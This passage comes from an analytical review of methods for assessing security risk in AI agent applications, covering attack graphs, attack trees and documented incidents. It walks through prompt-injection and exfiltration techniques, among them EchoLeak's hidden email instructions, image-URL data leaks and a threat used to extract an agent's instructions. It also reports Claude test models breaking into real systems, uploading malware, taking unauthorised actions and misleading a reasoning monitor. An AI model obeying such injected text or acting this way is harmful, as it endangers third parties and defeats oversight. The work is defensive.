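For the support agent, the model, the mail connector and the database permissions fit naturally under "Secure". "Defend" would apply if the company used a second AI system to search its logs for suspicious replies. AI also makes it easier to attack software that has nothing to do with AI. "Thwart" covers this risk, which an inventory of the company's own AI would miss.

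The draft arranges its advice under the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which fall into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This helps a company notice what it has forgotten, such as a plan for recovering after a leak. But a list of outcomes doesn't show how much each one lowers the likelihood of a loss, or how to add up the remaining risk. In December, Megas and colleagues were still asking reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect the priority of each item.

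The draft is also not meant to replace NIST's other frameworks. One of these, the AI Risk Management Framework, describes how to map, measure and manage the risks of AI in general. *CORTEX* criticises it for explaining what organisations should do without prescribing a method for aggregating risks or calculating a combined score.

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework is more specific about where to look, since its four elements cover the network and the operating system as well as the model. But dividing a system into elements provides no method for combining their risks. Adding up a risk figure for each element would count the support agent's email route more than once, which is also a problem with CENTRY's components.

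The two-part likelihood estimate in NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessments is the closest thing to an official rule for combining likelihoods. It combines the likelihood that an attack by a single route starts with the likelihood that it succeeds. It does not combine likelihoods across the email, software and insider routes.

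## Attack graphs and attack trees: modelled case studies of whole applications

AIVSS and the official frameworks deal with one flaw or one outcome at a time. Attack graphs and attack trees show how single steps join into routes to a loss event. An attack tree has the loss event at its root and branches into the ways an attacker could cause it. An attack graph also lets several routes pass through the same step, such as the theft of one password. Either diagram can combine a software flaw, a manipulated model and a dishonest employee.

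### From a software flaw to the training data

MulVAL is an open-source tool that draws attack graphs for company networks from a set of facts and rules. The facts describe the network, including which programs run on each machine, which known vulnerabilities they have and which connections the firewall allows. MulVAL can import many of these facts from network scanners and the National Vulnerability Database. The rules define what an attacker can do when certain facts hold. MulVAL then works out every attack route that the facts and rules allow.

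MulVAL's original rules did not cover machine learning, so they treated a file of training data like any other file. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, added the missing rules. They demonstrate them on an invented company whose website runs on a vulnerable version of the Apache web server. The web server can reach a database of training data, which has an SQL injection flaw, and the company retrains its model on that data every hour. In simplified form, three rules lead from the first flaw to the data (":-" means "if"):

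```
canRunCode(attacker, webServer) :-
    reachableFromInternet(webServer), hasFlaw(webServer, remoteCode).
canReach(attacker, database) :-
    canRunCode(attacker, webServer), firewallAllows(webServer, database).
canChange(attacker, trainingData) :-
    canReach(attacker, database), hasFlaw(database, sqlInjection),
    stores(database, trainingData).
```

The graph shows that outsiders can exploit the database's flaw by going through the web server. Someone who looked at the database alone might miss this, because the firewall blocks connections to it from the internet. Under another rule, an attacker who can change the training data can poison the model, so that after the next retraining it gives wrong answers to inputs the attacker has chosen.

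Linking software flaws to attacks on models makes up for a weakness in severity scores, which can understate the risk of an attack that other flaws make easier. Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts to compare the features that make attacks on models more or less severe, and turned the answers into scores. Poisoning attacks scored between 5.6 and 6.8, while some attacks that need only query access to the model scored almost 8. Poisoning scored lower because it requires write access to the training data, which is hard to get. In the invented company, two ordinary software flaws provide that access.

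To rank routes, Bitton and colleagues multiply likelihood by impact. Likelihoods multiply along a route, and the method combines alternative routes as if they were independent, so it would make the mistake with the shared password described earlier. The demonstration compares two ways to get a wrong answer from the model. In an evasion attack, someone poses as a customer and alters an input until the model misclassifies it. In the poisoning attack, the attacker goes through the web server and the database:

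$$\text{evasion: } 0.61 \times 0.33 = 0.20$$

$$\text{poisoning: } 0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \times 0.66 = 0.10$$

The last number in each line is the impact, and the others are likelihoods. Poisoning does more harm, but it needs three successes instead of one, so the method gives evasion priority.

That recommendation depends on a number the paper uses inconsistently. Its formula assigns a likelihood of 0.35 to a model attack with high performance and 0.71 to one with low performance, which is the wrong way round. The values come from a CVSS scale for complexity, where "high" means a flaw is hard to exploit, so somebody probably copied them without reversing the order. The worked example uses 0.35 for the low-performing poisoning attack, which makes more sense. With the printed formula, poisoning would also score 0.20 and the two routes would tie.

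The likelihoods also have no time frame. Bitton and colleagues reuse weights from version 2 of CVSS as probabilities, and every low-complexity flaw gets 0.71. By contrast, the support agent's 0.8% for each reachable flaw is the chance of a loss in a year. A score of 0.10 can help to rank routes, but it isn't a 10% chance of any defined event.

An attack graph could reveal a similar link in the support agent's application, even though the company did not train its model. Suppose an intruder on the server can write to the customer notes that the agent reads. Someone who breaks in through a software flaw could then get customer records either by copying them from the database, which works 40% of the time, or by planting instructions in the notes that make the agent send them out. If planting instructions also works 40% of the time, independently of copying, an intruder who tries both succeeds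 64% of the time, and the software likelihood rises from 3.9% to 6.2%. Restricting the server's access to the database, which seemed to halve the likelihood, would now lower it only to 5.1%. Assessing the server and the model separately would miss this route.

### Success rates along a chain of agents

Some applications divide the work among several language-model agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to cover these applications. An ATAG model lists, as facts, which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which can reach the internet or a mail server, which language model each one uses and which guardrails it lacks.

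Gandhi and colleagues started their own database of model weaknesses because language models had no equivalent of the CVE catalogue. At publication, it had 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three research papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists an attack, the model version, the tools the model could use and, if available, the attack success rate. One attack, which plants a malicious file among the documents that the model searches, has a recorded success rate of 64% against a small Llama 3 model.

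The team attacked two applications and produced a graph for each. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In one application, a trip planner, one agent picks the destination, a second researches it and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a sentence to the user's request that recommends a particular travel blog. The research agent opens the blog, which contains hidden text praising a bar, and the final itinerary sends the traveller to a location the attacker chose. ATAG needs three rules to model this attack, one per agent, and each rule requires the previous agent to have failed.

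The other application answers email, like the support agent, and the attack takes two messages. In the first, the attacker threatens to terminate the agent that sorts incoming mail and tells it to include its instructions in its output. The agent that drafts replies sends those instructions to the attacker, who learns how the application works. In the second message, marked as urgent, the attacker asks for a search of the past week's mail for subjects such as "Confidential". The drafting agent runs the search and sends back the senders, subjects and opening words of the emails it finds.

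ATAG multiplies success rates along a path, which can count the same step several times. In the email case, a weakness called "context ignoring" appears in the rules for three agents: one assigns tasks, one fetches mail and one sorts it. Suppose this weakness works 80% of the time and every other step always succeeds. If the three agents fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If a text that deceives one agent always deceives the others, which is plausible since they share a model, the attack succeeds 80% of the time. ATAG's procedure gives 0.8⁷, or 21%, if the rules carry no further discount. The rule for the data leak depends on three earlier results, each of which already includes the deception of the first agent, so that agent's 80% enters the product repeatedly.

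Guardrails cause the opposite problem, because ATAG records them only as present or missing. Its rules for prompt injection apply only if an agent lacks input sanitisation, a check that removes suspicious content. If the support agent had such a check and it missed 5% of injected emails, an analyst would still enter it as present, and the graph would contain no prompt injection.

ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying its success rate by the number of its interactions with other agents, which stands in for impact. That number may indicate how far an attack can spread, but it doesn't measure what the attacker gains. In the trip planner, the research agent has two interactions and the itinerary agent has one, so with equal success rates the research agent would score twice as high, even though the itinerary agent's output sends the traveller somewhere dangerous. The support agent works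 alone, so its score would be zero even though it can read the whole customer database.

### Scoring a path by its hardest step

Nagaraja and Bahsi study a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and calls other tools. They draw an attack-defence tree for each of three harms: manipulated medical guidance, leaked records and loss of access to records. The trees show safeguards next to the attack steps they hinder. They combine conventional attacks, such as intercepting web traffic, with attacks on the model's training and conversational attacks such as prompt injection.

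In the branch for prompt injection, an attacker first has to control something that reaches the model. The tree lists five ways to do this: take over a user's account, take over a user's computer, steal an access key, intercept the traffic, or be an authorised user with bad intentions. Any one of these is enough to move to the execution step, where the attacker injects instructions directly or hides them in a source the assistant consults.

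Each step gets an exploitability score from version 3.1 of CVSS:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

*AV* is how close the attacker must be, *AC* the complexity of the attack, *PR* the privileges it requires and *UI* whether a legitimate user has to do something. Conditions that make an attack easier have higher weights. An attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no user action scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value. If the complexity is high, the weight 0.77 becomes 0.44 and the score drops to 2.22.

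Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest score among alternative steps and the lowest among steps that must all succeed. They add impact only once, at the root, which is sensible because scoring it at every step would count the same harm repeatedly.

A small example illustrates the method. One precondition scores 2.8 and has low complexity, while an alternative scores 1.6 and has high complexity. The pair is assigned the higher score, 2.8. The execution step scores 2.1, so the path scores 2.1, the lower of the two values. A serious loss of confidentiality has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6, and the final score is 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7.

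Taking the minimum ignores how many steps a path has. One step with a score of 3.89 and five such steps in a row get the same result, although the attacker has to succeed five times on the longer path. This can change which route a company deals with first. If Bitton and colleagues had used the minimum in their demonstration, the likelihood of the poisoning route would have been 0.35 instead of 0.15. Its risk would have been 0.23, above the 0.20 for evasion, which would have reversed their recommendation.

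A more serious error comes from how the method sets the complexity of the execution step. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a precarious foothold makes the next step harder, so the method gives the execution step whichever complexity is more common among the preconditions and sets ties to "high". They call this conservative. A conservative assumption in security normally overstates the risk, but high complexity lowers the score.

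In the small example, the paper describes the result as a "tie-free majority" for high complexity, but one precondition has low complexity and the other high, which is a tie. If the tie counted as low complexity, the execution step would score about 3.7, the path 2.8 and the final result 6.4 instead of 5.7.

The vote can even make a system look safer when attackers gain a new way in. Suppose there is one precondition, with low complexity and a score of 3.89, followed by an injection that also scores 3.89. With the same impact as before, the path scores 7.5. Then someone discovers a second way in, with high complexity and a score of 2.22. Attackers can still do everything they could do before, but the vote is now tied, so the injection's score drops to 2.22 and the path's to 5.9. A better rule would score each precondition together with its own version of the execution step and take the highest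 result, which here would stay at 7.5.

Before any safeguards are applied, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks they model are possible over the network without special access, and that each goal has one dominant kind of impact with the same value. They suggest using the scores to compare safeguards and the trees to find weaknesses. The trees are more useful, because scores this close together have the same drawback as AIVSS scores.

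### What safeguards do to the result

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a safeguard as a change in a step's CVSS values. A stronger login, for instance, raises the privileges an attacker needs. The table shows the results of their defence packages for two branches. In the "task control" branch, the attacker tampers with the software that assigns tasks to the model and its tools. The cost scale runs from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (a programme for the whole organisation).

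| Package | Prompt injection: score | Cost | Task control: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Strengthen the main preconditions | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| Strengthen all preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Strengthen the execution step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Strengthen both | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

The main precondition for prompt injection is a hijacked computer. Securing users' devices helps only a little, because account theft and malicious users then become the easiest ways in. Strengthening the execution step, for example by separating instructions from data more clearly and normalising text to break hidden commands, helps more and can cost less.

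The last package for prompt injection adds human approval of high-impact actions, which is expensive, and the score stays at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as useful information, because an organisation can use it to avoid paying twice for the same reduction. But the score doesn't fall because it is calculated by taking the minimum, which ignores improvements to any step except the hardest. The paper still recommends human approval as a last resort, which is better advice than leaving it out because the score doesn't change.

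Impact also contributes 3.6 to the score whatever the safeguards do, so even a path that almost nobody could follow would score just above 3.6. In the drop from 7.5 to 5.3, the total fell by less than a third, but exploitability, the only part that safeguards can change, fell by more than half.

Van hamme and colleagues use attack trees to test safeguards on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Their framework, MATRA, rates likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, then uses a table to convert each pair to a risk rating from 1 to 9. In their scenario, the only developer of an online booking service uses OpenClaw to run commands, query the live customer database and answer support emails. The developer instructs it through the messaging app Telegram.

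In the scenario closest to the support agent's email route, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. To steal other customers' records, the attacker has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. Both are easy in the default setup and the harm would be great, so the risk is 9.

The obvious safeguard, a sandbox that runs the agent's commands in isolation and without network access, leaves the risk at 9. The sandbox stops the agent from sending records with a command-line program, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside it and can still send email. The agent can also put the data into the web address of an image in a Telegram message. When the app loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server without the developer clicking on anything.

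Two other safeguards together lower the risk to 3, only by blocking the ways data can leave. An allow-list restricts who can receive email from the agent, and output sanitising removes web addresses with encoded data from its messages. The model is as easy to manipulate as before, because the agent still has to read customers' emails.

The rating of 3 seems too optimistic for this attacker, however. The attacker is a customer, and the agent has to answer customers. If customers' addresses are on the allow-list, the agent can still email the stolen records to the attacker as ordinary text, which a check for suspicious web addresses would not catch. The support agent has the same problem, since its job is to reply to whoever wrote in. It would be safer to let its query tool open only that person's record.

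MATRA also covers accidents. In one scenario, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers get false cancellation notices and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk 6. A read-only database role lowers it to 3 because it blocks the mistaken command. It would also block the correct command, so the developer would have to cancel the unpaid bookings another way. As an alternative, Van hamme and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would let the agent still cancel bookings.

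The ratings of 6 and 3 are probably also one level too high for an accident. MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact across all threat sources, which here is the impact of deliberate corruption. The paper rates the impact of accidental database corruption as moderate. That would make the risk 4 before the change and 2 after.

Van hamme and colleagues caution that their min-max rule may underestimate risk. This caveat applies to the theft scenario, where three ways out that each have a low likelihood get the same rating as one. The rule also hides progress, because the sandbox blocks one way out but the score stays at 9.

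### Known flaws and insiders in the models

All four methods could in principle represent the support agent's three routes in one diagram. The published models include less than that.

| Study | Known software flaws | Insiders | Predictions checked against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | Yes, matched to the installed software | Possible, but not in the demonstration | No |
| Gandhi and colleagues | No, only attacks on models | No | The graphs reproduce attacks the team had staged |
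| Nagaraja and Bahsi | As a source of scores for comparable steps | A "malicious user", scored like a software flaw | No |
| Van hamme and colleagues | No | Listed as a threat source, but not assessed | No |

Only the model of Bitton and colleagues would respond properly to a patch. If the company updated its web server, the fact about the flaw would be removed from the model, and so would the poisoning route. In the healthcare study, the CVE numbers belong to flaws in other products that resemble the steps in the tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi intend their method for systems still being designed, which have no installed software to scan, so this is reasonable. But a hospital that had patched every flaw on the list would get the same scores as one with a dozen unpatched servers.

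ATAG and the earlier extension both run on MulVAL, so an analyst could probably combine their rules with MulVAL's original ones. For the support agent, the combined graph could contain both the mail connector's flaws and the model's weaknesses. The analyst would have to write the rules that link them, such as one stating that an intruder who can edit customer notes can inject instructions into the agent.

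Insiders are harder to include. Bitton and colleagues have a rule under which a malicious person with access to the model's file, who could be an employee, can obtain the model. But their method gives every fact that isn't a vulnerability a likelihood of 1. If an analyst entered one of the support agent's forty insiders as malicious, the graph would treat the theft as certain, while the company's estimate for all forty is 2% a year. The graph can show what a dishonest employee could do, but the chance that there is one has to come from other evidence, and the method would need a place to enter it.

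The healthcare study gives its malicious user an exploitability score of 2.84, based on a software flaw that requires ordinary user privileges. The score measures how easily such a person could act, so it doesn't depend on how many staff a hospital has. Restricting what each role can do lowers the score to 1.23, but monitoring prompts doesn't change it, because Nagaraja and Bahsi count only safeguards that make a single attack harder. They say detection reduces risk in other ways, which the score leaves out. This is a large omission for insiders, because a company can't stop a support worker from opening the records the job requires, so it relies mainly on noticing misuse.

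Leaving insiders out of the OpenClaw scenario makes sense because the developer works alone. A company where forty people can access customer records would have to include them. MATRA's list of threat sources already covers ordinary and privileged insiders, so adding them to a tree would be easy, but an expert would still have to judge their likelihood.

### Predicted routes and working attacks

An attack graph predicts that certain routes will work. Gandhi and colleagues come closest of the four to testing such predictions, and they report that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated. But they wrote its rules for those same attack scenarios, so the result shows that MulVAL's language can describe attacks on agents, not that ATAG would find an attack its rules weren't written for.

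The rules for the email case follow the staged attack so closely that ATAG could miss a simpler one. They allow the theft of confidential mail only after the attacker has used the threatening message to obtain the application's instructions. If a new model resisted such threats, ATAG would find no route to the theft, but an attacker who guessed how the application worked could still attempt it by sending only the second message.

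Writing rules by hand also takes expertise, which is one reason to automate it. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) keeps MulVAL as the reasoning engine and generates rules for it, but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested the attacks they predicted by running them. Their system reads an agent's source code and draws a graph of the agent's components, connections and guardrails. It searches public vulnerability databases and security reports for weaknesses in similar components, and uses an AI coding tool to look for new weaknesses in the code. It then follows the graph from places where outside input enters to dangerous operations, such as running a command. For each path, it writes an attack, embeds it in a realistic multi-turn conversation and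 runs it against the agent with the original guardrails in place.

The team tried this on five popular open-source agents for software work. On average, AgentLens predicted 14 paths per agent and confirmed 8.8 vulnerabilities, or 63% of the number of paths, in about 40 minutes. Of the 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 have received CVE numbers. AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, the agent-building tool with the exploited flaws. The researchers could confirm none from an earlier tool that analyses code without running attacks.

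More than a third of the paths were unconfirmed, which shows why attack graphs need testing. If the support agent's company drew 14 routes on a whiteboard and treated each as open, it might spend much of its budget on routes that don't work. But an unconfirmed path isn't necessarily safe, since a more skilled attacker might succeed where the automatic attack failed.

AgentLens doesn't estimate how often anyone will attack, so the 63% can't serve as a likelihood. It concentrates on flaws in the agent's code and barely covers staff with legitimate access. The company could still use the procedure to test its own three routes. In a copy of the application with invented customers, testers could send the injected emails, try the five reachable flaws, and log in as a support worker to see how many records they could export before anyone noticed. Each test would replace a judgement in the tree with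 an observation. Routes missing from the tree would remain untested, and AgentLens doesn't report how many working attacks its graphs missed.

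## Incidents in deployed applications: which routes were used

An attack graph contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Incidents can reveal others, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct. Security researchers found EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, intruders used a website chatbot's access to copy data from hundreds of companies. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models that should have had no internet connection broke into real organisations' systems. The last case happened in testing, not in a deployed product, but it also involved a model, tools, permissions and software that somebody had configured.

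| | EchoLeak | Salesloft Drift | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's part | Obeyed a stranger's email | None reported | Attacked real systems to complete an exercise |
| Software's part | Gaps in a link filter and in browser rules | No product flaw identified | A misconfigured test network, and weak security at the victims |
| Access involved | Everything the employee could read | Stolen keys to customers' records | Unintended internet access |
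| Safeguards that failed | Injection detector, link removal, list of approved websites | The supplier's monitoring and its protection of the keys | Network isolation and monitoring |
| Known loss | None | Data from hundreds of companies | Real companies' passwords and data |

### EchoLeak: an injected email and three software gaps

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the EchoLeak attack, which the security company Aim Security discovered. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem meant for a human. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and internal files for relevant material, finds the email and follows the instructions. It puts the most sensitive information it has found into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically,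 which sends the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had three safeguards in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and the browser could load images only from approved domains. The wording of the email got past the classifier, and the filter did not recognise one way of writing links. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that with these two gaps alone, the employee would still have had to click on a link. The approved-domain rule blocked the version of the attack that needed no click until Aim found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would fetch outside addresses on request. The theft therefore depended both on the model following the email's instructions and on ordinary software letting the data out.

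Aim worked on each of the three safeguards until it found a gap, and after that the same kind of email could pass all three repeatedly. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would therefore underestimate the risk of such a chain. If each missed 5% of everyday attacks, the product would be one in 8,000. It remained uncertain whether Copilot would retrieve the email, since that depended on what the employee asked. Aim raised the chance with one long email that covered many workplace topics.

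Aim built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before anyone published it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that a route existed, but it doesn't show how often attackers use it. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. But Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article, had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

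The flaw's public record shows that vulnerability data can be a poor fit for a case like this. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. They differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected systems beyond Copilot and let an attacker alter some data. The record also gives an EPSS score of 7.2% for November 2026, 18 months after the fix. If the score stayed at that level, there would be a 59% chance of an observed attempt within a year. Companies that use Copilot have nothing left to patch, so an assessor who included this score in the software route would be counting a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. In the support agent's estimate, a similar leak would belong to the model route anyway, because a stranger's email triggers it.

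### Salesloft Drift: an AI product whose model nobody attacked

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to let visitors get in touch, and had connected it to Salesforce, the system that held Cloudflare's customer support records (Cloudflare, 2025). The connection relied on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application use another without a password.

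According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, intruders got into the account where Salesloft kept its source code and used it between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took tokens belonging to Drift's customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders used these tokens to export data from Salesforce from 8 to 18 August. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700.

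None of these accounts mentions an attack on the chatbot's model, so a model with an attack success rate of zero would have made no difference. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thefts did not come through a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft said no weakness in Drift led to them. Salesloft did not explain in its published findings how the intruders had entered its source code account. The first step could have been a stolen password, a software flaw or an insider's help. An assessor may therefore be unable to assign even a widely investigated incident to a route.

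Cloudflare's timeline shows how little time a victim may have to stop a theft. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days finding out what they contained. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. In its first public notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to renew the connection but did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August that it was affected. Staff who review logs after the event, like those who oversee the support agent, could not have stopped the copying.

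The support agent's estimate does not include this kind of theft. Its 4% software likelihood covers recorded flaws in the company's own components, and its 2% insider likelihood covers forty employees and their accounts. Neither covers a supplier that holds a key to the customer database. If the company put the chance of such a theft at 1% a year, the total likelihood would rise only from 14.9% to 15.7%. But if the thief copied the whole database, at a cost of $2 million, the expected annual loss would rise by $20,000, more than the email and insider routes contribute together.

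Supplier thefts also come in clusters, since one break-in led to losses at hundreds of companies within days. They can also lead to further incidents. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text taken from its support cases. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. If an intruder had used one before then, the victim might have recorded an ordinary case of stolen credentials, with no visible link to a chatbot.

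### Anthropic's tests: an open network and a reckless model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three incidents, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

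In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

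The models used basic techniques against the victims, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. A scan for CVE numbers would generally miss such weaknesses. To a victim, this was an ordinary break-in by an outsider, and it would belong in the victim's risk estimate whether the outsider was a person or a model.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation. But in a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from several points in the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence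 was unambiguous.

Both poor isolation and the models' behaviour contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it carried on in most re-runs. Internet access can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

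The July review is unusual among incident reports because it gives the number of runs Anthropic checked. Six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to use because the first search missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth incident, which raised the count to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but dividing seven by that total would mean little because the search included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. By contrast, in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

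The 80% figure is the chance of harm once the isolation has failed and the exercise offers no legitimate solution. The rate of one in 23,500 also reflects how rarely those conditions occurred. To estimate the value of better isolation, an assessor needs separate figures for how often the conditions occur and how often harm follows when they do.

The incidents also show that a safeguard can fail together with the model it monitors. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But one set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

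### What incident collections count

A company can't judge from three well-known cases which routes are common. Collections of incidents cover more cases, but how common each route appears in them depends on which incidents their compilers include.

OWASP compiled the most relevant set of incidents for its August 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security vendor, gives the details. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them contained enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents determined the rest.

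Prompt injection came first in the vote and stayed first on the list. But Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports OWASP's own statement that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The statement implies a rough upper limit on its share. If each classified incident counts once, at least ten other categories had as many incidents as prompt injection or more, so its share can't exceed one in eleven:

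$$\frac{6{,}639}{11} \approx 603 \text{ incidents, or } 9.1\%$$

Even if all 1,075 unclassified incidents were prompt injections, the share of the full collection would be at most 22%.

The list has no category for stolen credentials or insiders. The nearest category for the Drift thefts would be "supply chain", which ranked fourth, and an employee who exports a customer table directly would fit no category. Verizon's breach report includes insiders, but it covers all breaches, with or without AI. Trellix's survey covers only insider incidents. An assessor can't combine shares from these sources in a single pie chart, because the shares are fractions of different totals.

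OWASP also publishes a periodic round-up of notable cases. Its first for 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and Claw Times reports that it contains eight major incidents. In one, attackers used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so AI was their tool and not the target. Eight cases are too few to calculate shares from. Even if they were a random sample and none had involved an insider, the true share of insider cases could still be as high as 31%. They are also not a random sample, because they were chosen for their importance.

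Whether the three reconstructed cases appear in a vulnerability database also has little to do with the harm they did. EchoLeak has a record, although no customer is known to have lost anything. The Drift thefts may have none, because neither Salesforce nor Salesloft reported a product flaw. They could also be counted as one incident or as 700 in a collection of breaches.

The choice of category can be just as arbitrary. Ravia assigns EchoLeak to three classes in an earlier OWASP list and considers indirect prompt injection the best fit. Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because many real attacks combine several techniques. A collection that records only one label for EchoLeak leaves out either the model's part or the software's. Someone classifying Anthropic's incidents in July would probably have chosen "misconfiguration", but in September they might have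 chosen "excessive agency", OWASP's category for harm a model does because it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

### Does prompt injection deserve first place?

The gap between the vote and the incidents may mean that experts overrate prompt injection. It is the best-known weakness specific to language models, it makes for striking demonstrations, and the people who vote on such a list spend much of their time on it. In O'Reilly's survey of security professionals, only 11% named it as a main concern. EchoLeak, the most famous example in a commercial product, caused no known loss, while the Drift thefts affected hundreds of companies and did not involve prompt injection.

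OWASP prefers a different explanation, a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti adds that exposure is growing. Every new tool connection gives a model more untrusted text to read, attackers can hide instructions in images or audio, and an instruction that reaches an agent's long-term memory can affect many later sessions.

The source of the data gives OWASP's explanation some independent support, because a model's tendency to obey injected text rarely gets a CVE number. The collection would therefore contain few prompt injections even if attacks were common. Victims may also not notice the attacks. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

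Still, the low count of prompt injection incidents can't be evidence that the defences work. A high count would also have supported ranking prompt injection first, so an argument that a low count is a sign of danger needs another observation that could prove it wrong. If defences explain the low count, companies with weak defences should suffer more prompt injection losses than similar companies with strong ones. OWASP's collection can't be used for this comparison because it has no information about companies without incidents.

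The two sides disagree partly because they mean different risks. For the support agent, the yearly likelihood of a loss by email is 87% without the outbound filter and 9.5% with it. A practitioner who votes on what would happen without safeguards is estimating the first figure, while incident records reflect something closer to the second, so both can be right. But a company whose estimate already includes the filter should not raise the 9.5% to account for the defence effect, since that figure depends on the filter continuing to work.

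First place itself also seems to rest on judgement more than on the stated weights. Invicti writes that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both put it second, its weighted average rank is 2.0. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would average at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

and finish behind it. Either OWASP combined scores in which prompt injection led the vote by a wide margin, or it kept prompt injection first for other reasons.

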